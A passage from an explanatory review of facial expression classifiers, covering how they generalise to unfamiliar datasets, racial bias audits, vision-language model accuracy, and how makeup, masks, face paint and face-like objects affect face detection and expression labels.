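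Pooling did little better than choosing the right single source. Picking the best of the eleven sources for each test collection, with hindsight, already gives an average of about 64%. Turnbull and colleagues found no benefit from combining two sources. Their FERPlus model scored 80.96% on RAF-DB, while a model trained on both FERPlus and AffectNet scored 76.96%. Their other two combinations also did worse than the better of their two sources alone. Pooling is still the safer choice for a developer who doesn't know which collection most resembles the faces the classifier will be used on.

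Progress since 2021 has been slower on unfamiliar faces than on familiar ones. Suresh and colleagues' network, trained on RAF-DB, scored 85.3% on that dataset and 45.3% on AffectNet. Turnbull and colleagues' much larger transformer scored about 8 points higher on RAF-DB and about 4 points higher on AffectNet. The comparison is only approximate because the two teams prepared their images differently.

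Commercial services did no better: on average, Amazon Rekognition scored 30 points lower than networks trained on each collection, Face++ 25 points lower and Microsoft Azure 17, although Suresh and colleagues had Azure results for only seven collections. Some of these errors were not caused by unfamiliar faces. Rekognition had no neutral label, so it got every neutral face wrong, and neutral faces made up 41% of the test images in Aff-Wild2, a set of video frames. Face++ found no face in 68% of the FER2013 images. Microsoft withdrew its emotion service in June 2022.

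People often misread facial expressions too. Suresh and colleagues cite a comparison by Dupré and colleagues that used two collections of filmed expressions. Human observers were right 72.5% of the time, while eight commercial products were right between 48% and 62% of the time.

### Posed faces and race

Many research photographs show posed expressions, unlike the images a camera records in a car or shop. Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, examined 381 images from AffectNet and 380 from RAF-DB, two datasets of supposedly natural expressions. They judged 46.5% of the AffectNet sample and 35.3% of the RAF-DB sample to be posed.

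Khan and Stinson counted a smile as posed if the lips had moved but the cheeks had not risen. For other expressions, they looked for recognisable actors in film scenes, plain single-colour backgrounds, and people who looked straight at the camera under what seemed to be artificial light. These clues are reasonable but fallible, since a person can show a real feeling in front of a plain wall. The researchers also drew equal numbers of each expression, so their percentages don't describe the full collections, where happy faces are much more common. Their audit is a good reason to expect a further loss of accuracy in everyday use, but we can't estimate the size of that loss from it because they didn't measure accuracy separately on posed and spontaneous faces.

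Khan and Stinson then tested two classifiers for racial bias, one trained on RAF-DB and one on AffectNet. The test images came from FairFace, a collection of about 108,000 faces whose race annotators had judged by eye. They sampled up to 50 images for each combination of race and predicted expression, and checked whether each person was actually smiling or had a neutral face.

Among faces that the classifiers had labelled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous, 23.4% of those seen as White were smiling. The share was 33% for faces seen as Black, 35.2% for Indian, 35.6% for East Asian and 37.7% for Southeast Asian faces. These four differences from White faces were statistically significant, but those for Latino and Middle Eastern faces were not. The gap was wider for neutral expressions, which appeared on 32.7% of the negatively labelled White faces and 41.6% to 53.9% of those in the other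 six groups. All six differences were significant.

Khan and Stinson conclude that the classifiers are more likely to give a negative label to a smiling person who is not White. That may well be true, but their percentages don't show it, because they depend on how many people in each group were smiling. In an invented example, a classifier recognises every real frown and mislabels 2% of smiles as negative, whatever the person's race. In a group with 70 smiles and 5 frowns per 100 photographs, 1.4 of the 6.4 negative labels, or 22%, would go to smiling people. With 80 smiles and 3 frowns, it would be 1.6 of 4.6, or 35%. A direct test would count how many of the smiling faces in each group receive a negative label.

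A plausible cause of such a bias is that only 4% of the training images that Khan and Stinson sampled showed people with the darkest skin tones. The sample was too small for them to check whether annotators had also labelled those faces more negatively.

### Do vision-language models generalise better?

A vision-language model learns from huge numbers of internet images and texts, and answers questions about a picture in words. In tests from 2025, the best general-purpose ones did about as well as a good expression classifier that had been trained on another collection, even though general-purpose models are not fitted to any single expression collection.

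Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) report the largest of these tests in *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*. They gave 20 models 11,072 test images from four collections, along with the list of permitted labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest overall accuracy, at 61.55%. The table compares the results on three of the collections with Turnbull and colleagues' figures, in percent.

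| Test set | Classifier trained on the same collection | Classifiers trained on another collection | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Best of the 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAF-DB | 92.9 | 72.2 and 81.0 | 73.0 | 78.7 |
| FERPlus | 85.2 | 58.8 and 74.5 | 68.3 | 72.3 |
| AffectNet | 66.2 | 41.8 and 49.5 | 48.3 | 50.5 |

The comparison slightly disadvantages the vision-language models, because Zhang and colleagues kept contempt as an eighth label on some of the test sets and most of the models almost never recognised it. But it may also favour them, because the test photographs came from the internet and some may have been in the models' training data, which companies like Google don't disclose.

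GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored only about 23% overall. Zhang and colleagues report that both models tended to answer "neutral" for low-quality pictures, and attribute this to the models' limited visual perception. GPT-4o scored 22.9% on RAF-DB and 19.5% on SFEW, about the same as a program that always answered "neutral" would score (about 22% and 20%). Low-quality pictures are unlikely to explain scores this low, since *Learning Transferable Facial Emotion Representations* (2025) lists an accuracy of 75.8% on RAF-DB for GPT-4V, an older model from the same company. The prompt or the way the newer models handle questions about faces seems a more likely cause, although neither paper tests this.

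Accuracy depends heavily on how the question is worded. Castrillón-Santana and colleagues asked seven vision-language models for a one-word answer in four different ways. One version of PaliGemma averaged 63% over AffectNet, FERPlus and RAF-DB when the question listed the seven expressions, and 44% when it asked which "basic facial expression" the person was displaying. The larger of two Florence-VL models did worse with the list, scoring 24% with it and 54% without it. The scoring also adds some noise. Models often replied with a word outside the seven, so the researchers used ChatGPT to draw up a list of synonyms, which counts "annoyed" as neutral and "concerned" as fear.

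In one comparison, vision-language models did far better than ResEmoteNet, a specialised expression classifier, on datasets that ResEmoteNet had not been trained on. This result is better evidence about ResEmoteNet than about expression classifiers in general. Trained on AffectNet and tested on RAF-DB, ResEmoteNet scored 15%, about the level of random guessing, while Turnbull and colleagues' transformer scored 72%. A gap that wide suggests a fault in the set-up, such as a mismatch in how the images were prepared.

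Models adapted to faces performed similarly. In *Learning Transferable Facial Emotion Representations from Large-Scale Semantically Rich Captions*, a model that had not been trained on the labelled test collections scored 51.9% on AffectNet, where nine classifiers trained on RAF-DB scored between 42.7% and 51.9%. On RAF-DB it scored 67.0%, in the middle of the 55.8% to 72.7% range for five classifiers trained on AffectNet. *FEALLM* (2025) tuned a vision-language model for facial emotion, and it reached 69.95% on RAF-DB without training on it, compared with 72% and 81% for Turnbull and colleagues' transferred classifiers.

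General-purpose vision-language models have trouble with video too. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues, 2026) found that they did worse than specialised video classifiers on two collections of clips. The specialised classifiers had trained on other clips from the same collections, so the comparison did not test how well they generalise. Shuffling the frames barely changed the vision-language models' accuracy, which suggests that they treat a clip as an unordered set of stills and miss how an expression develops.

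Agarwal and colleagues also found that Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on emotions whose English names are common in books, with a correlation of 0.79 across eleven emotions. They take this as a sign that rare emotions are also rare in its training data. The specialised classifiers also did worse on rare emotions. One had an F1 score of 0.70 for happiness and 0.18 for contempt.

The newest models in these comparisons date from 2025, and companies have released stronger ones since, so the scores may understate how well current vision-language models classify expressions on unfamiliar faces.

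### Intent classifiers

None of these studies tested a classifier said to detect deception or hostile intent, so their figures can't be used to estimate how such a system would perform.

A sound test of a system like iBorderCtrl's lie detector would need people who appear nowhere in the training films, since a model can learn to recognise individuals. They would have to be real travellers with something at stake, and researchers would need a way to establish afterwards who had lied. Researchers can test volunteers who are not in the training films and know which of them lied on instruction, but these volunteers are not real travellers with something at stake. Independent tests that meet all three conditions may exist, but without one there is no basis for quoting an accuracy figure at a border.

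Moving a lie detector from volunteers to travellers is also harsher than moving an expression classifier from FERPlus to AffectNet. The classifier's task stays the same when the photographs change, and it still lost 18 points on average in Turnbull and colleagues' tests. For the lie detector, the behaviour itself may change, because a volunteer following a researcher's script has little reason to fear getting caught.

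## What do makeup, face paint and masks do to the prediction?

Makeup, paint or a mask can cause an error at any stage between the camera and the label. Thick paint may hide the pattern that the face detector relies on, in which case the classifier never receives an image. The program may mistake a painted line for the edge of a lip or jaw, misplace its landmark points and crop the picture badly. Even in a good crop, paint can look like an expression that the person isn't making, or hide the real one. Masks and sunglasses also hide part of the face and add an object that may be rare in the training photographs.

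All of these are covariate shifts, since a smile behind a mask is still a smile.

### A neutral face with a painted smile

The following example and its numbers are invented. An actor with a relaxed face and closed lips has painted his skin white and drawn a broad dark smile from the corners of his mouth up onto his cheeks. The correct label is neutral.

The detector marks five points on his face: the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. It puts the mouth points at the ends of the painted smile. His eyes are 60 pixels apart. His real mouth is 50 pixels wide and 60 pixels below his eyes, and the tip of his nose is halfway between his eyes and mouth. The painted mouth is 90 pixels wide, and its ends are 15 pixels higher than the real corners.

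Suppose the program resizes each face so that its five points fit a standard layout as closely as possible, and the actor's real features match that layout exactly. The best scale, in the least-squares sense, is

s = Σ t · d / Σ |d|² = 6,750 / 7,920 ≈ 0.85

where d is a detected point and t is its place in the layout, each measured from the centre of its own set of five. The program therefore shrinks the face by 15%, and more background gets into the crop. Some of the classifiers that Wang tested lost accuracy quickly when the crop was looser. A program that aligns faces by the eyes alone, as Wang's did, would avoid this error.

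Inside the crop, the paint produces the same kind of edges as a mouth. A window that responds to a dark lip above bright teeth also responds to dark paint above white paint. Later layers combine these edges into a long curve that turns up at both ends, which in the training photographs usually belonged to a smile. If this curve raises the happy score to 3, the relaxed brow raises the neutral score to 2 and the other five labels score 0, softmax gives happy 62% and neutral 23%.

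The paint can hide an expression in the same way. If the actor frowns and his lowered eyebrows add 2 to angry instead of neutral, happy still gets 62%. A real network might react differently, for example if training had made it depend more on raised cheeks than on the mouth.

### Tests of expression classifiers on painted faces

Few published studies test expression classifiers on painted faces. Tests on clown makeup, facial tattoos or theatre masks are even harder to find, and so are painted-face tests of classifiers that detect single facial movements.

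The most direct evidence comes from BookClub, a collection of photographs of 21 people posing six expressions and a neutral face, sometimes with their eyes closed. They posed without makeup, in artistic makeup, and in wigs, glasses, masks or headdresses. The makeup artists, some of them professionals, used theatrical pigments. In *Elements of Active Continuous Learning and Uncertainty Self-Awareness*, Selitskiy (2025) trained seven convolutional networks of the same design on this collection and combined their predictions by vote. The vote was correct for the expression in 39.6% of 11,125 test images and for the person in 68.2%.

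The low expression score can't be attributed to the makeup. In *Batch Transformer Architecture*, Selitskiy (2025) trained a similar network on 838 front-facing BookClub photographs and tested it on 227 others, all without makeup, and it scored 36%. That network had much less training data, so comparing the two scores doesn't show how much makeup affects accuracy, or whether it raises or lowers it. Some of the errors may come from the acting, and Selitskiy shows one volunteer who struggled to look angry.

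The larger test also mixed makeup with other coverings, and probably with some plain faces, since BookClub's 57 sessions with makeup or coverings, at about 168 photographs each, contain only about 9,600 images. A proper test would compare the same people in the same poses with and without paint. BookClub already has the photographs needed, but neither of Selitskiy's papers reports this comparison.

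Everyday makeup is probably less of a problem. About half of AffectNet's faces appear to have eye makeup, so a network trained on them learns from many thousands of examples. This suggests that makeup has only a small effect on expression labels, but the effect would have to be measured directly to confirm that.

### Evidence from face detection

Expression classifiers and identification systems both depend on a face detector, so tests of detectors apply to both. For *Impact of Facial Tattoos and Paintings on Face Recognition Systems*, Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues (2021) collected 500 pairs of photographs from the internet, each pair showing the same person with and without a facial tattoo or face paint. The table gives the percentage of photographs in which three detectors found no face.

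| Share of the face covered | dlib | MTCNN | Commercial detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Less than a third | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| One to two thirds | 6.6 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| More than two thirds | 13.6 | 20.4 | 13.6 |

MTCNN, the usual detector in expression research, missed one in five of the most heavily covered faces. Many of the missed faces had paint or ink around the eyes. The detectors also sometimes drew their most confident box around something that wasn't a face, and an expression classifier would then label whatever was in the box. Ibsen and colleagues did not report tattoos and paint separately, so their figures can't show whether one is worse.

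They also tested identification, with the systems set to accept 0.1% of pairs showing two different people. For heavily covered faces, an open-source system called ArcFace failed to match 30.9% of the pairs that showed the same person, and a commercial system failed to match 19.8%. In both systems, more than half of these failures happened before the comparison because the software could not process the painted photograph. An expression system that uses the same detector would also fail on those faces, however good its classifier was.

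### Evidence from identification

Researchers have studied makeup's effect on identification, in which a program estimates whether two photographs show the same person, for longer than its effect on expression classification. In *Makeup challenges automated face recognition systems* (SPIE Newsroom, 2013), Antitza Dantcheva, Cunjian Chen and Arun Ross describe a test of four identification programs on 99 women from YouTube makeup tutorials. Errors were much more common when only one of the two photographs showed makeup than when both or neither did. Eye makeup had the strongest effect.

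The size of the effect depends on how much makeup a person wears and where. In *Facial Cosmetics Database and Impact Analysis on Automatic Face Recognition*, Eckert, Kose and Dugelay used a texture-based method that predates deep learning. It identified heavily made-up faces only about two thirds as often as bare ones. But lip makeup made it easier to identify people from the mouth alone, which Eckert and colleagues attribute to a clearer outline. Lipstick might also make a real smile easier to classify, though nobody in these studies tested that.

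Newer work still finds that makeup affects face recognition. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) reports that fewer true matches failed for white women in one collection after the researchers balanced makeup use between men and women. In *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021), ordinary makeup applied at random reduced the share of video frames in which a system identified people from 47.57% to 33.73%. Makeup designed by an algorithm to cause errors reduced it much further.

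*Investigation into the reliability of facial recognition systems* (2020) tested the open-source program dlib on two collections of faces to examine makeup and expression together. The equal error rate, measured at the setting where a program rejects true matches as often as it accepts false ones, was under 1% with either full makeup or varied expressions alone. With both, it was 4.68%, so the combined effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects. These rates measure errors in recognizing the person, not in labeling the expression. The result suggests that tests on neutral faces with makeup could miss problems that appear only when people also smile or frown.

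Theatrical makeup can have a much greater effect on identification, but the effect varies widely between designs. *BookClub artistic makeup and occlusions face data* (Selitskiy, Selitskaya and Koloeridi, 2020) trained AlexNet, an older convolutional network, on about 6,200 plain BookClub photographs. In most sessions with makeup or coverings, the network identified the person correctly in 93% to 100% of photographs. In some sessions with dark, high-contrast paint or professional makeup, accuracy was close to zero, and the network sometimes named the wrong person with high confidence.

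The best-known claim about face paint is much less well supported. The security company Sophos (2018) reported a claim by a blogger called Tahkion that Juggalo makeup defeats facial recognition. Juggalos are fans of the hip-hop duo Insane Clown Posse and paint their faces like black-and-white clowns. The black area below the mouth often stops short of the chin, and Tahkion's pictures showed software placing the jawline along the edge of the paint. This was an informal test on a few examples, with no error rates, and it concerned identifying people, not classifying expressions. An expression classifier that crops faces using MTCNN's five points might avoid this mistake, because none of those points is on the jaw.

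### Masks, visors and sunglasses

*Emotion Categorization from Faces of People with Sunglasses and Facemasks* (Shehu, Browne and Eisenbarth, 2021) measures the effect of coverings on expression labels more directly. The researchers used CK+, a collection of short clips in which people move from a neutral face to a posed expression. They trained a convolutional network, VGG19, on uncovered frames and tested it on 350 other uncovered frames, 50 for each of seven labels. They then used software to add each covering to the test frames and tested the network again. Because training is partly random, they repeated it 30 times. The table gives accuracy in percent.

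| Covering | Average of 30 runs | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.15 | 98.57 |
| Clear visor | 89.95 | 94.29 |
| Sunglasses | 66.69 | 84.86 |
| Mask with a clear window over the mouth | 35.37 | 48.86 |
| Full mask | 22.75 | 26.29 |

The mask with a window hides the nose, cheeks and chin but leaves the eyes, eyebrows and mouth visible. It lowered accuracy by 62 percentage points on average, twice as much as sunglasses that covered the eyes. Some of this loss must come from the hidden areas, because a wrinkled nose is an important sign of disgust and the best model recognised none of the disgusted faces. But it recognised none of the sad faces either, although their eyebrows and mouths were visible. Much of the loss probably comes from the mask itself, whose outline and blank surface were absent from the training images, since even the clear visor, which hides nothing, lowered accuracy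 by 7 points.

When the mask had a window, the best model correctly labelled 94% of happy faces and 98% of surprised ones. With a full mask, it correctly labelled only 14% and 12%, and it called 74% of the happy faces and 68% of the neutral ones angry.

The model labelled 63% of all the masked faces "angry", when only one in seven was, so a hospital robot that used it would treat most of its masked patients as angry. A model that uses one label so often will get most of the faces with that label right. This could explain why angry faces seemed to be an exception, with 84% labelled correctly under the full mask. Shehu and colleagues suggest that the visible eyebrows and forehead helped, which may also be true.

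Sunglasses had the least predictable effect. The reported margin of error implies that accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 18 points, compared with less than 1 point on uncovered faces. Networks with the same design and nearly the same ordinary test score could therefore perform very differently on faces with sunglasses, and a developer who tested only uncovered faces would be unlikely to notice.

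These figures come from posed expressions and digital coverings, so they may not match the accuracy losses in a clinic or on a street. A real mask creases, casts shadows and moves with the jaw. Shehu and colleagues also located each face before they covered it, so their results don't include any failures to detect a covered face.

The 97% score on uncovered faces probably overstates how accurate the network would be on new people. Shehu and colleagues treated each frame from the last half of a clip as a separate image and picked the test frames at random, so nearly identical frames of one person could end up in both the training and test sets. The drop from 97% to 23% is still good evidence that masks reduce this network's accuracy, because the test frames were otherwise the same.

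### Training on covered faces

Developers can recover much of the lost accuracy by training on covered faces. To classify the expressions of people in virtual-reality headsets, Georgescu and Ionescu (2019) blacked out the upper half of the faces in their training images. This forced the networks to use the lower half and made them more accurate on covered faces. Barros (2021), in *I Only Have Eyes for You*, studied how FaceChannel, a small convolutional network, changes when it has to process masked faces, and found that the training scheme matters.

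On CK+, a classifier built for the upper face alone has reached 96% accuracy, while VGG19, trained on whole faces, scored 23% under a full mask. The two tests used different methods, so the 73-point gap doesn't measure exactly how much accuracy training recovers. But it suggests that the eyes and forehead contain enough information to tell CK+'s posed expressions apart, and that VGG19 failed largely because it hadn't been trained on masked faces.

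Training on masked faces seems to restore less accuracy when the people are also new to the network. Researchers trained four networks on JAFFE, a collection of images of ten Japanese women, with four kinds of mask added to each face. The best network scored 97.8% on masked faces when the same women appeared in the training and test images, but 74.2% when the test women were new to it. On UIBVFED, a collection of computer-generated characters, the best scores were 73.7% when the characters appeared in both sets and 59.6% when the test characters were new.

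Training also can't restore information that the mask hides. In tests on FERPlus, the best accuracy was 86.1% on uncovered faces, 82.8% with virtual-reality goggles and 71.2% with masks. Hiding the mouth thus lowered accuracy by about 15 points, and hiding the eyes by about 3. One would expect the opposite from identification, where the eyes matter most.

There is less evidence on whether training on painted faces helps. In the BookClub experiment, Selitskiy supplied the correct labels for 112 test images on which the seven networks' predictions seemed uncertain, and briefly retrained the networks with those labels. Accuracy on identity rose from 57% to 85%, but accuracy on expression fell from 29% to 20%. (These scores use a different voting rule from the earlier ones.) Each retraining set had only 128 images, the size of one training batch, so the expression networks may have fitted those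 few faces and become less accurate on the rest.

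## What happens when the input is an object that looks like a face?

A picture of a wall socket that looks startled is a semantic shift for an expression classifier, because a socket cannot be startled. Seeing a face in an object or a random pattern is called pareidolia, and a picture in which people see such a face is a pareidolic image.

The face detector must identify an object, such as an electrical socket, as a face before the classifier can label it. If it does, the classifier will return an expression. Researchers have studied the detector much more closely than the classifier.

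### Does the detector accept the object?

*Seeing Faces in Things* (Hamilton, Stent and colleagues, 2024) presents the largest collection of such images. The team searched a public index of 5.85 billion web pictures for phrases such as "accidental faces", removed pictures of real people and animals, and kept about 5,000. A single annotator drew a box around each illusory face and recorded, among other things, its apparent emotion and whether someone had designed the object to look like a face. According to MIT, Mark Hamilton's mother, a retired banker, did much of the labelling. The annotator judged 31% of the faces happy and 47% accidental.

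Hamilton and colleagues then tested two versions of RetinaFace, a leading face detector. The smaller was built on a network called MobileNet and the larger on ResNet50. Both were trained on WIDER FACE, which has 32,203 photographs containing 393,703 human faces. The researchers also trained copies of each detector for ten more passes, replacing 90% of the usual photographs with images of another kind.

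They scored the detectors by average precision, which combines the share of a detector's boxes that are correct with the share of annotated faces it finds. A detector that found one illusory face in five and drew no false boxes would score about 20%. The table gives average precision on the pareidolic images, in percent.

| Extra training | MobileNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | 2.8 |
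| More human faces | 9.8 | 3.6 |
| Animal faces | 16.7 | 15.4 |
| Pareidolic images | 33.9 | 27.1 |
| Animal faces and pareidolic images | 36.4 | 31.7 |

The detectors trained only on human faces missed nearly all of the illusory ones, and lowering the confidence threshold for reporting a face made little difference. Blurring the training photographs or adding noise or fog to them helped slightly, but most other distortions didn't help at all. Training the detectors on animal faces helped much more, even though their training still included no illusory faces.

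Hamilton and colleagues say that training on animal faces closed about half of the gap between a detector trained on human faces and one trained on pareidolic images. This is true for ResNet50 (11.8 of 23.5 points), but for MobileNet it closed only 29% of the gap (6.9 of 24.1 points). Training on pareidolic images also improved the detection of animal faces, more than any other change they tried. They suggest that people see faces in things partly because our ancestors needed to spot animals as well as each other. The experiment is consistent with that idea, but it only shows how detectors behave.

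Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, cropped 4,522 of the same images to the illusory face, with a small margin, and ran a standard RetinaFace detector on each crop. It detected a face in only 51 of them (1.1%). The rate was 2.5% for faces that the annotator had described as human-like and 0.7% for the rest, and it was higher for faces that were easy to spot (1.5%) than for hard ones (0.2%). These percentages are not comparable with average precision, which also depends on how the detector ranks its boxes and where it puts them.

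A detector like this keeps most face-like objects away from the expression classifier. The few that get through tend to be the ones that look most like faces, so testing a classifier on a random sample of pareidolic images would not show how it handles the objects it receives in practice. A fixed camera could also send the same object through repeatedly. If the detector accepts the front of a parked van in one frame, it will probably accept it in the next thousand.

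How well a face detector screens out these objects depends on how the developers trained it. The detector in a photo app that also finds cats and dogs will probably accept more sockets and car fronts as faces than one trained only on people. Some programs skip detection because the user crops the picture by hand, so the object goes straight to the classifier.

### Why some patterns look like faces

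People don't see faces in every textured surface, and Hamilton and colleagues offer two simple mathematical models of why. The first treats a random image as a sum of patterns, from broad patches of light and dark to fine stripes. Each pattern has a random strength, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ. The image resembles a face if every strength comes close to a target value a, with a tolerance of γ. For one pattern, the probability density of a match is

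P(a) = exp(−a² / (2(σ² + γ²))) / √(2π(σ² + γ²))

Suppose a pattern's target strength is 3 and the tolerance is 1. The density of a match is 0.004 if σ is 0, 0.081 if σ is 2.8 and 0.013 if σ is 30. If the pattern's strength varies too little, it is almost never strong enough, and if it varies too much, any particular strength is unlikely. A whole face needs all of its patterns to match, so their densities multiply. Very smooth images lack the detail to form a face, while very detailed ones have so many patterns that they seldom all match.

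The second model replaces patterns with features. A face has four regions, for two eyes, a nose and a mouth, and each must contain exactly one feature of its own kind and none of the other three kinds. If features land at random, with an average of λ of each kind per region, one region meets this condition with probability λe^(−4λ). For all four regions the probability is

P = λ⁴ · e^(−16λ)

The share of images that pass is highest at λ = 1/4, when each region has an average of one feature of any kind, but it is still only about one in 14,000. It falls to about one in 360,000 at λ = 0.05 and about one in nine million at λ = 1.

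Both models therefore predict that illusory faces are most common in images of intermediate complexity. To test this, Hamilton and colleagues showed each of 14 people 270 images of random noise at nine levels of detail, from soft blobs to fine grain, and asked how many faces they saw in each image. All 14, including one who reported difficulty recognising people, saw the most faces at an intermediate level. The fine-tuned detectors also found the most faces at intermediate levels when tested on 5,000 noise images, as did the old Viola–Jones detector.

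These results support the prediction, but they can't show which model is better because both models make it. They also come from tests on noise rather than on images of objects such as sockets or headlamps. A developer could reasonably expect more false detections on foliage or rough plaster than on a blank wall, but would have to measure the rate on photographs from the actual camera.

### What training makes a network treat objects as faces?

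A detector reports only whether it found a face. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, looked inside networks to see whether they represent illusory faces more like real faces or more like objects. They trained five copies of VGG16, a convolutional network, on different tasks:

- naming objects
- identifying individual people
- naming objects and identifying people
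- naming objects and detecting whether a face is present
- identifying people and detecting whether an object is present

None of the five networks was trained on pareidolic images. Gupta and Dobs then gave each network 32 real faces, 32 pareidolic images and 32 pictures of similar objects that don't look like faces. For every pair of pictures, they measured the difference in the network's internal activity as one minus the correlation between the two sets of activations. They compared these differences with two idealised patterns, one that groups pareidolic images with real faces and one that groups them with objects.

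The network trained only to identify people matched the first pattern weakly in every layer, with a correlation of at most 0.12, and the second much better, at up to 0.58. For the network trained only to name objects, the highest correlations were 0.31 and 0.43. Learning to name objects thus made the network's representations of illusory and real faces more similar, while learning to tell people apart made them less similar.

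Gupta and Dobs also covered parts of the pareidolic images to find which pixels led each network to classify the images as faces. Only the network trained both to name objects and to identify people relied on the face-like features. In that network, about 72% of the area of the "eyes" and 67% of the "mouth" contributed to the "face" classification.

The researchers compared the networks with brain recordings from 22 people who viewed the same pictures. In the recordings, illusory faces most resembled real faces after 165 milliseconds and objects after 255 milliseconds. The three networks trained to name objects matched the recordings best, but the highest correlation was only 0.14, and adding face identification did not raise it. The evidence that human-like pareidolia needs both kinds of training therefore comes mainly from the covering test and from changes across the networks' layers.

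Most expression classifiers are trained on faces alone, like the network that only identified people, although many start from a network already trained to recognize objects. Their inner layers may well distinguish a socket from a face, but the final layer has no output for the difference.

Detectors can also learn to reproduce some of the variation in human judgments. In a conference abstract, *The strength of face pareidolia varies across images*, Villani and Maiello (2026) compared seven people with two versions of RetinaFace that they had fine-tuned on Hamilton and colleagues' images. The test used 25 pictures at each of three difficulty levels, plus 25 controls. On harder pictures, people found fewer of the faces, took longer and rated them as less face-like, and both detectors were less confident. People's ratings of individual images agreed fairly well with one another (average correlation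 0.70). Because the researchers had trained both detectors to find illusory faces, we can't tell from this result how an ordinary detector would behave.

### Running an expression classifier on a house

There seems to be no published test of a neural expression classifier on a large set of images of objects that look like faces. The nearest thing is a 2012 conference poster, *Pareidolia analysis of architecture*, in which Ostwald, Hong and Chalup ran face detection and expression software on drawings of two houses, Le Corbusier's Villa Savoye and Frank Lloyd Wright's Robie House. The software used support vector machines, an older method that draws boundaries between classes of examples. It was trained on 280 photographs of human faces and had eight labels, the usual seven plus contempt.

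The researchers drew each house's south front as it would look on a morning and an afternoon in both June and December, then reduced the drawings to black-and-white edges. The software moved a window of varying size over each drawing and labelled the contents whenever it accepted them as a face. It found 57 to 64 faces in each drawing of the Villa Savoye and 38 to 75 in each of the Robie House.

On average, the software labelled 31% of the Villa Savoye's faces angry and 24% disgusted, compared with 24% and 20% for the Robie House. If the eight labels were equally common, each would account for 12.5%. The labels also changed with the sunlight. On a December morning, the most common label on the Robie House was surprised, at 24%, and happy reached 21%. Anger was much more common on a June afternoon, when the shadows were stronger.

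The experiment confirms that such a program will assign expressions to a wall, and that moving the shadows is enough to change them. It gives no error rate, because nobody asked people whether they saw faces in the same places or what expressions they saw. The researchers also chose the edge drawings partly because they gave the most convincing detections. The high share of anger might reflect something face-like in the houses, or the software might label most patterns of straight dark lines angry. Running it on the same drawings with their parts shuffled would have helped distinguish these explanations.

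### Shuffled faces and plain patches

Chen and colleagues ran that kind of control on six general vision models, which had to classify the face in each picture as human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. The results are therefore about the type of face rather than its expression. The main test used 400 illusory faces that the annotator had described as something other than human. For comparison, the researchers also tested a version of each one cut into 64 shuffled tiles, and a plain patch of its average colour. The table gives the percentage of pictures that each of four models labelled human.

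| Model | Real faces | Illusory faces | Shuffled tiles | Plain colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 100 | 59 | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 100 | 51 | 59 | 100 |
| SmolVLM | 93 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 71 | 19 | 86 | 31 |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL had similar results on illusory faces but differed on inputs without a face. LLaVA-1.5 chose "human" less often when the arrangement of eyes and mouth was gone, so its answer depended at least partly on the face. Qwen2-VL chose "human" for every plain patch. It gave the same answer when Chen and colleagues sent the question without a picture, so its answer on a blank input came from the question's wording.

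The results depended heavily on how the question was worded. The figures above come from a version that described the categories as kinds of face, for example "a human face". When the question listed only the category names, LLaVA-1.5 labelled 11% of the illusory faces human. When the question included a note that the picture might contain a face-like pattern, and a broader definition of "human" that covered human-like patterns, the model labelled 96% of the illusory faces human, but it also labelled every plain patch human.

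CLIP picks the written description that best matches a picture. It put only 0.5% of the shuffled pictures in the "other" category when the researchers described that category as "none of the above", but 62% when they used descriptions of actual things, such as "household objects without a face". A developer who adds a "not a face" label to an expression classifier may have a similar problem, and would probably need to train that label on many real examples of sockets, walls and car fronts.

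LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM are small open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters. The leading models of 2026 may do much better, but Chen and colleagues' controls would be just as useful for testing them.

### People agree on the expressions of objects

People seem to agree quite well about which teapots smile, which makes the label "happy" on a smiling teapot harder to dismiss as meaningless. In *A shared mechanism for facial expression in human faces and face pareidolia*, Alais, Xu and colleagues (2021) showed people 40 real faces and 40 images of face-like objects for a quarter of a second each. They rated every picture eight times on a scale from very angry to very happy.

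In the first experiment, with 15 people, the average ratings were consistent between participants and covered a similar range for objects and real faces. Individual ratings varied slightly more for objects. People would probably agree less about everyday objects, because Alais and colleagues chose images that gave a strong impression of a face and ranged from clearly angry to clearly happy. The study also used a single scale, so it can't show whether people agree on which objects look disgusted or afraid.

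People also rated a picture as slightly happier after seeing a happy one and slightly angrier after seeing an angry one. This happened both from objects to human faces and from human faces to objects, but the effect was stronger when the object came first. Alais and colleagues conclude that people use a common mechanism to judge both. A frozen classifier has no such carry-over, though earlier objects can affect a model that updates itself in use.

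### What would a correct answer be?

If the correct answer for an electrical socket is always "not a face", every expression label is an error, and a detector that ignores the socket is correct. Ignoring a socket that looks startled is a miss, however, if the correct answer is the expression people see.

Whether the correct answer is "not a face" or the expression people see can change which of two systems ranks higher. In a hypothetical test on 100 images of objects that look like faces, system A's detector finds a face in one image, and its classifier gives that image the expression people see. System B's detector finds a face in 70 images, and its classifier matches people on 50 of them. If the correct answer is "not a face", A makes one error and B makes 70. If the correct answer is the expression people see, A makes 99 errors and B makes 50 (30 missed faces and 20 wrong labels).

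Hamilton and colleagues' detection scores follow the second rule, because they count a box around an illusory face as correct. The detector that scored 3.6% did badly at finding illusory faces, but a developer working on driver monitoring or surveillance should want a low score. According to MIT's account, the images could help reduce false detections in self-driving cars and robots, and help designers control whether a product seems to have a face.

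For most expression and intent classifiers, "not a face" is the better rule, because their users want to know about a person. The second rule, which gives each picture the label that most people would choose, makes sense for a product designer who wants to predict how customers will react to a kettle. It also turns the semantic shift into a covariate shift, because each picture now has a right label.

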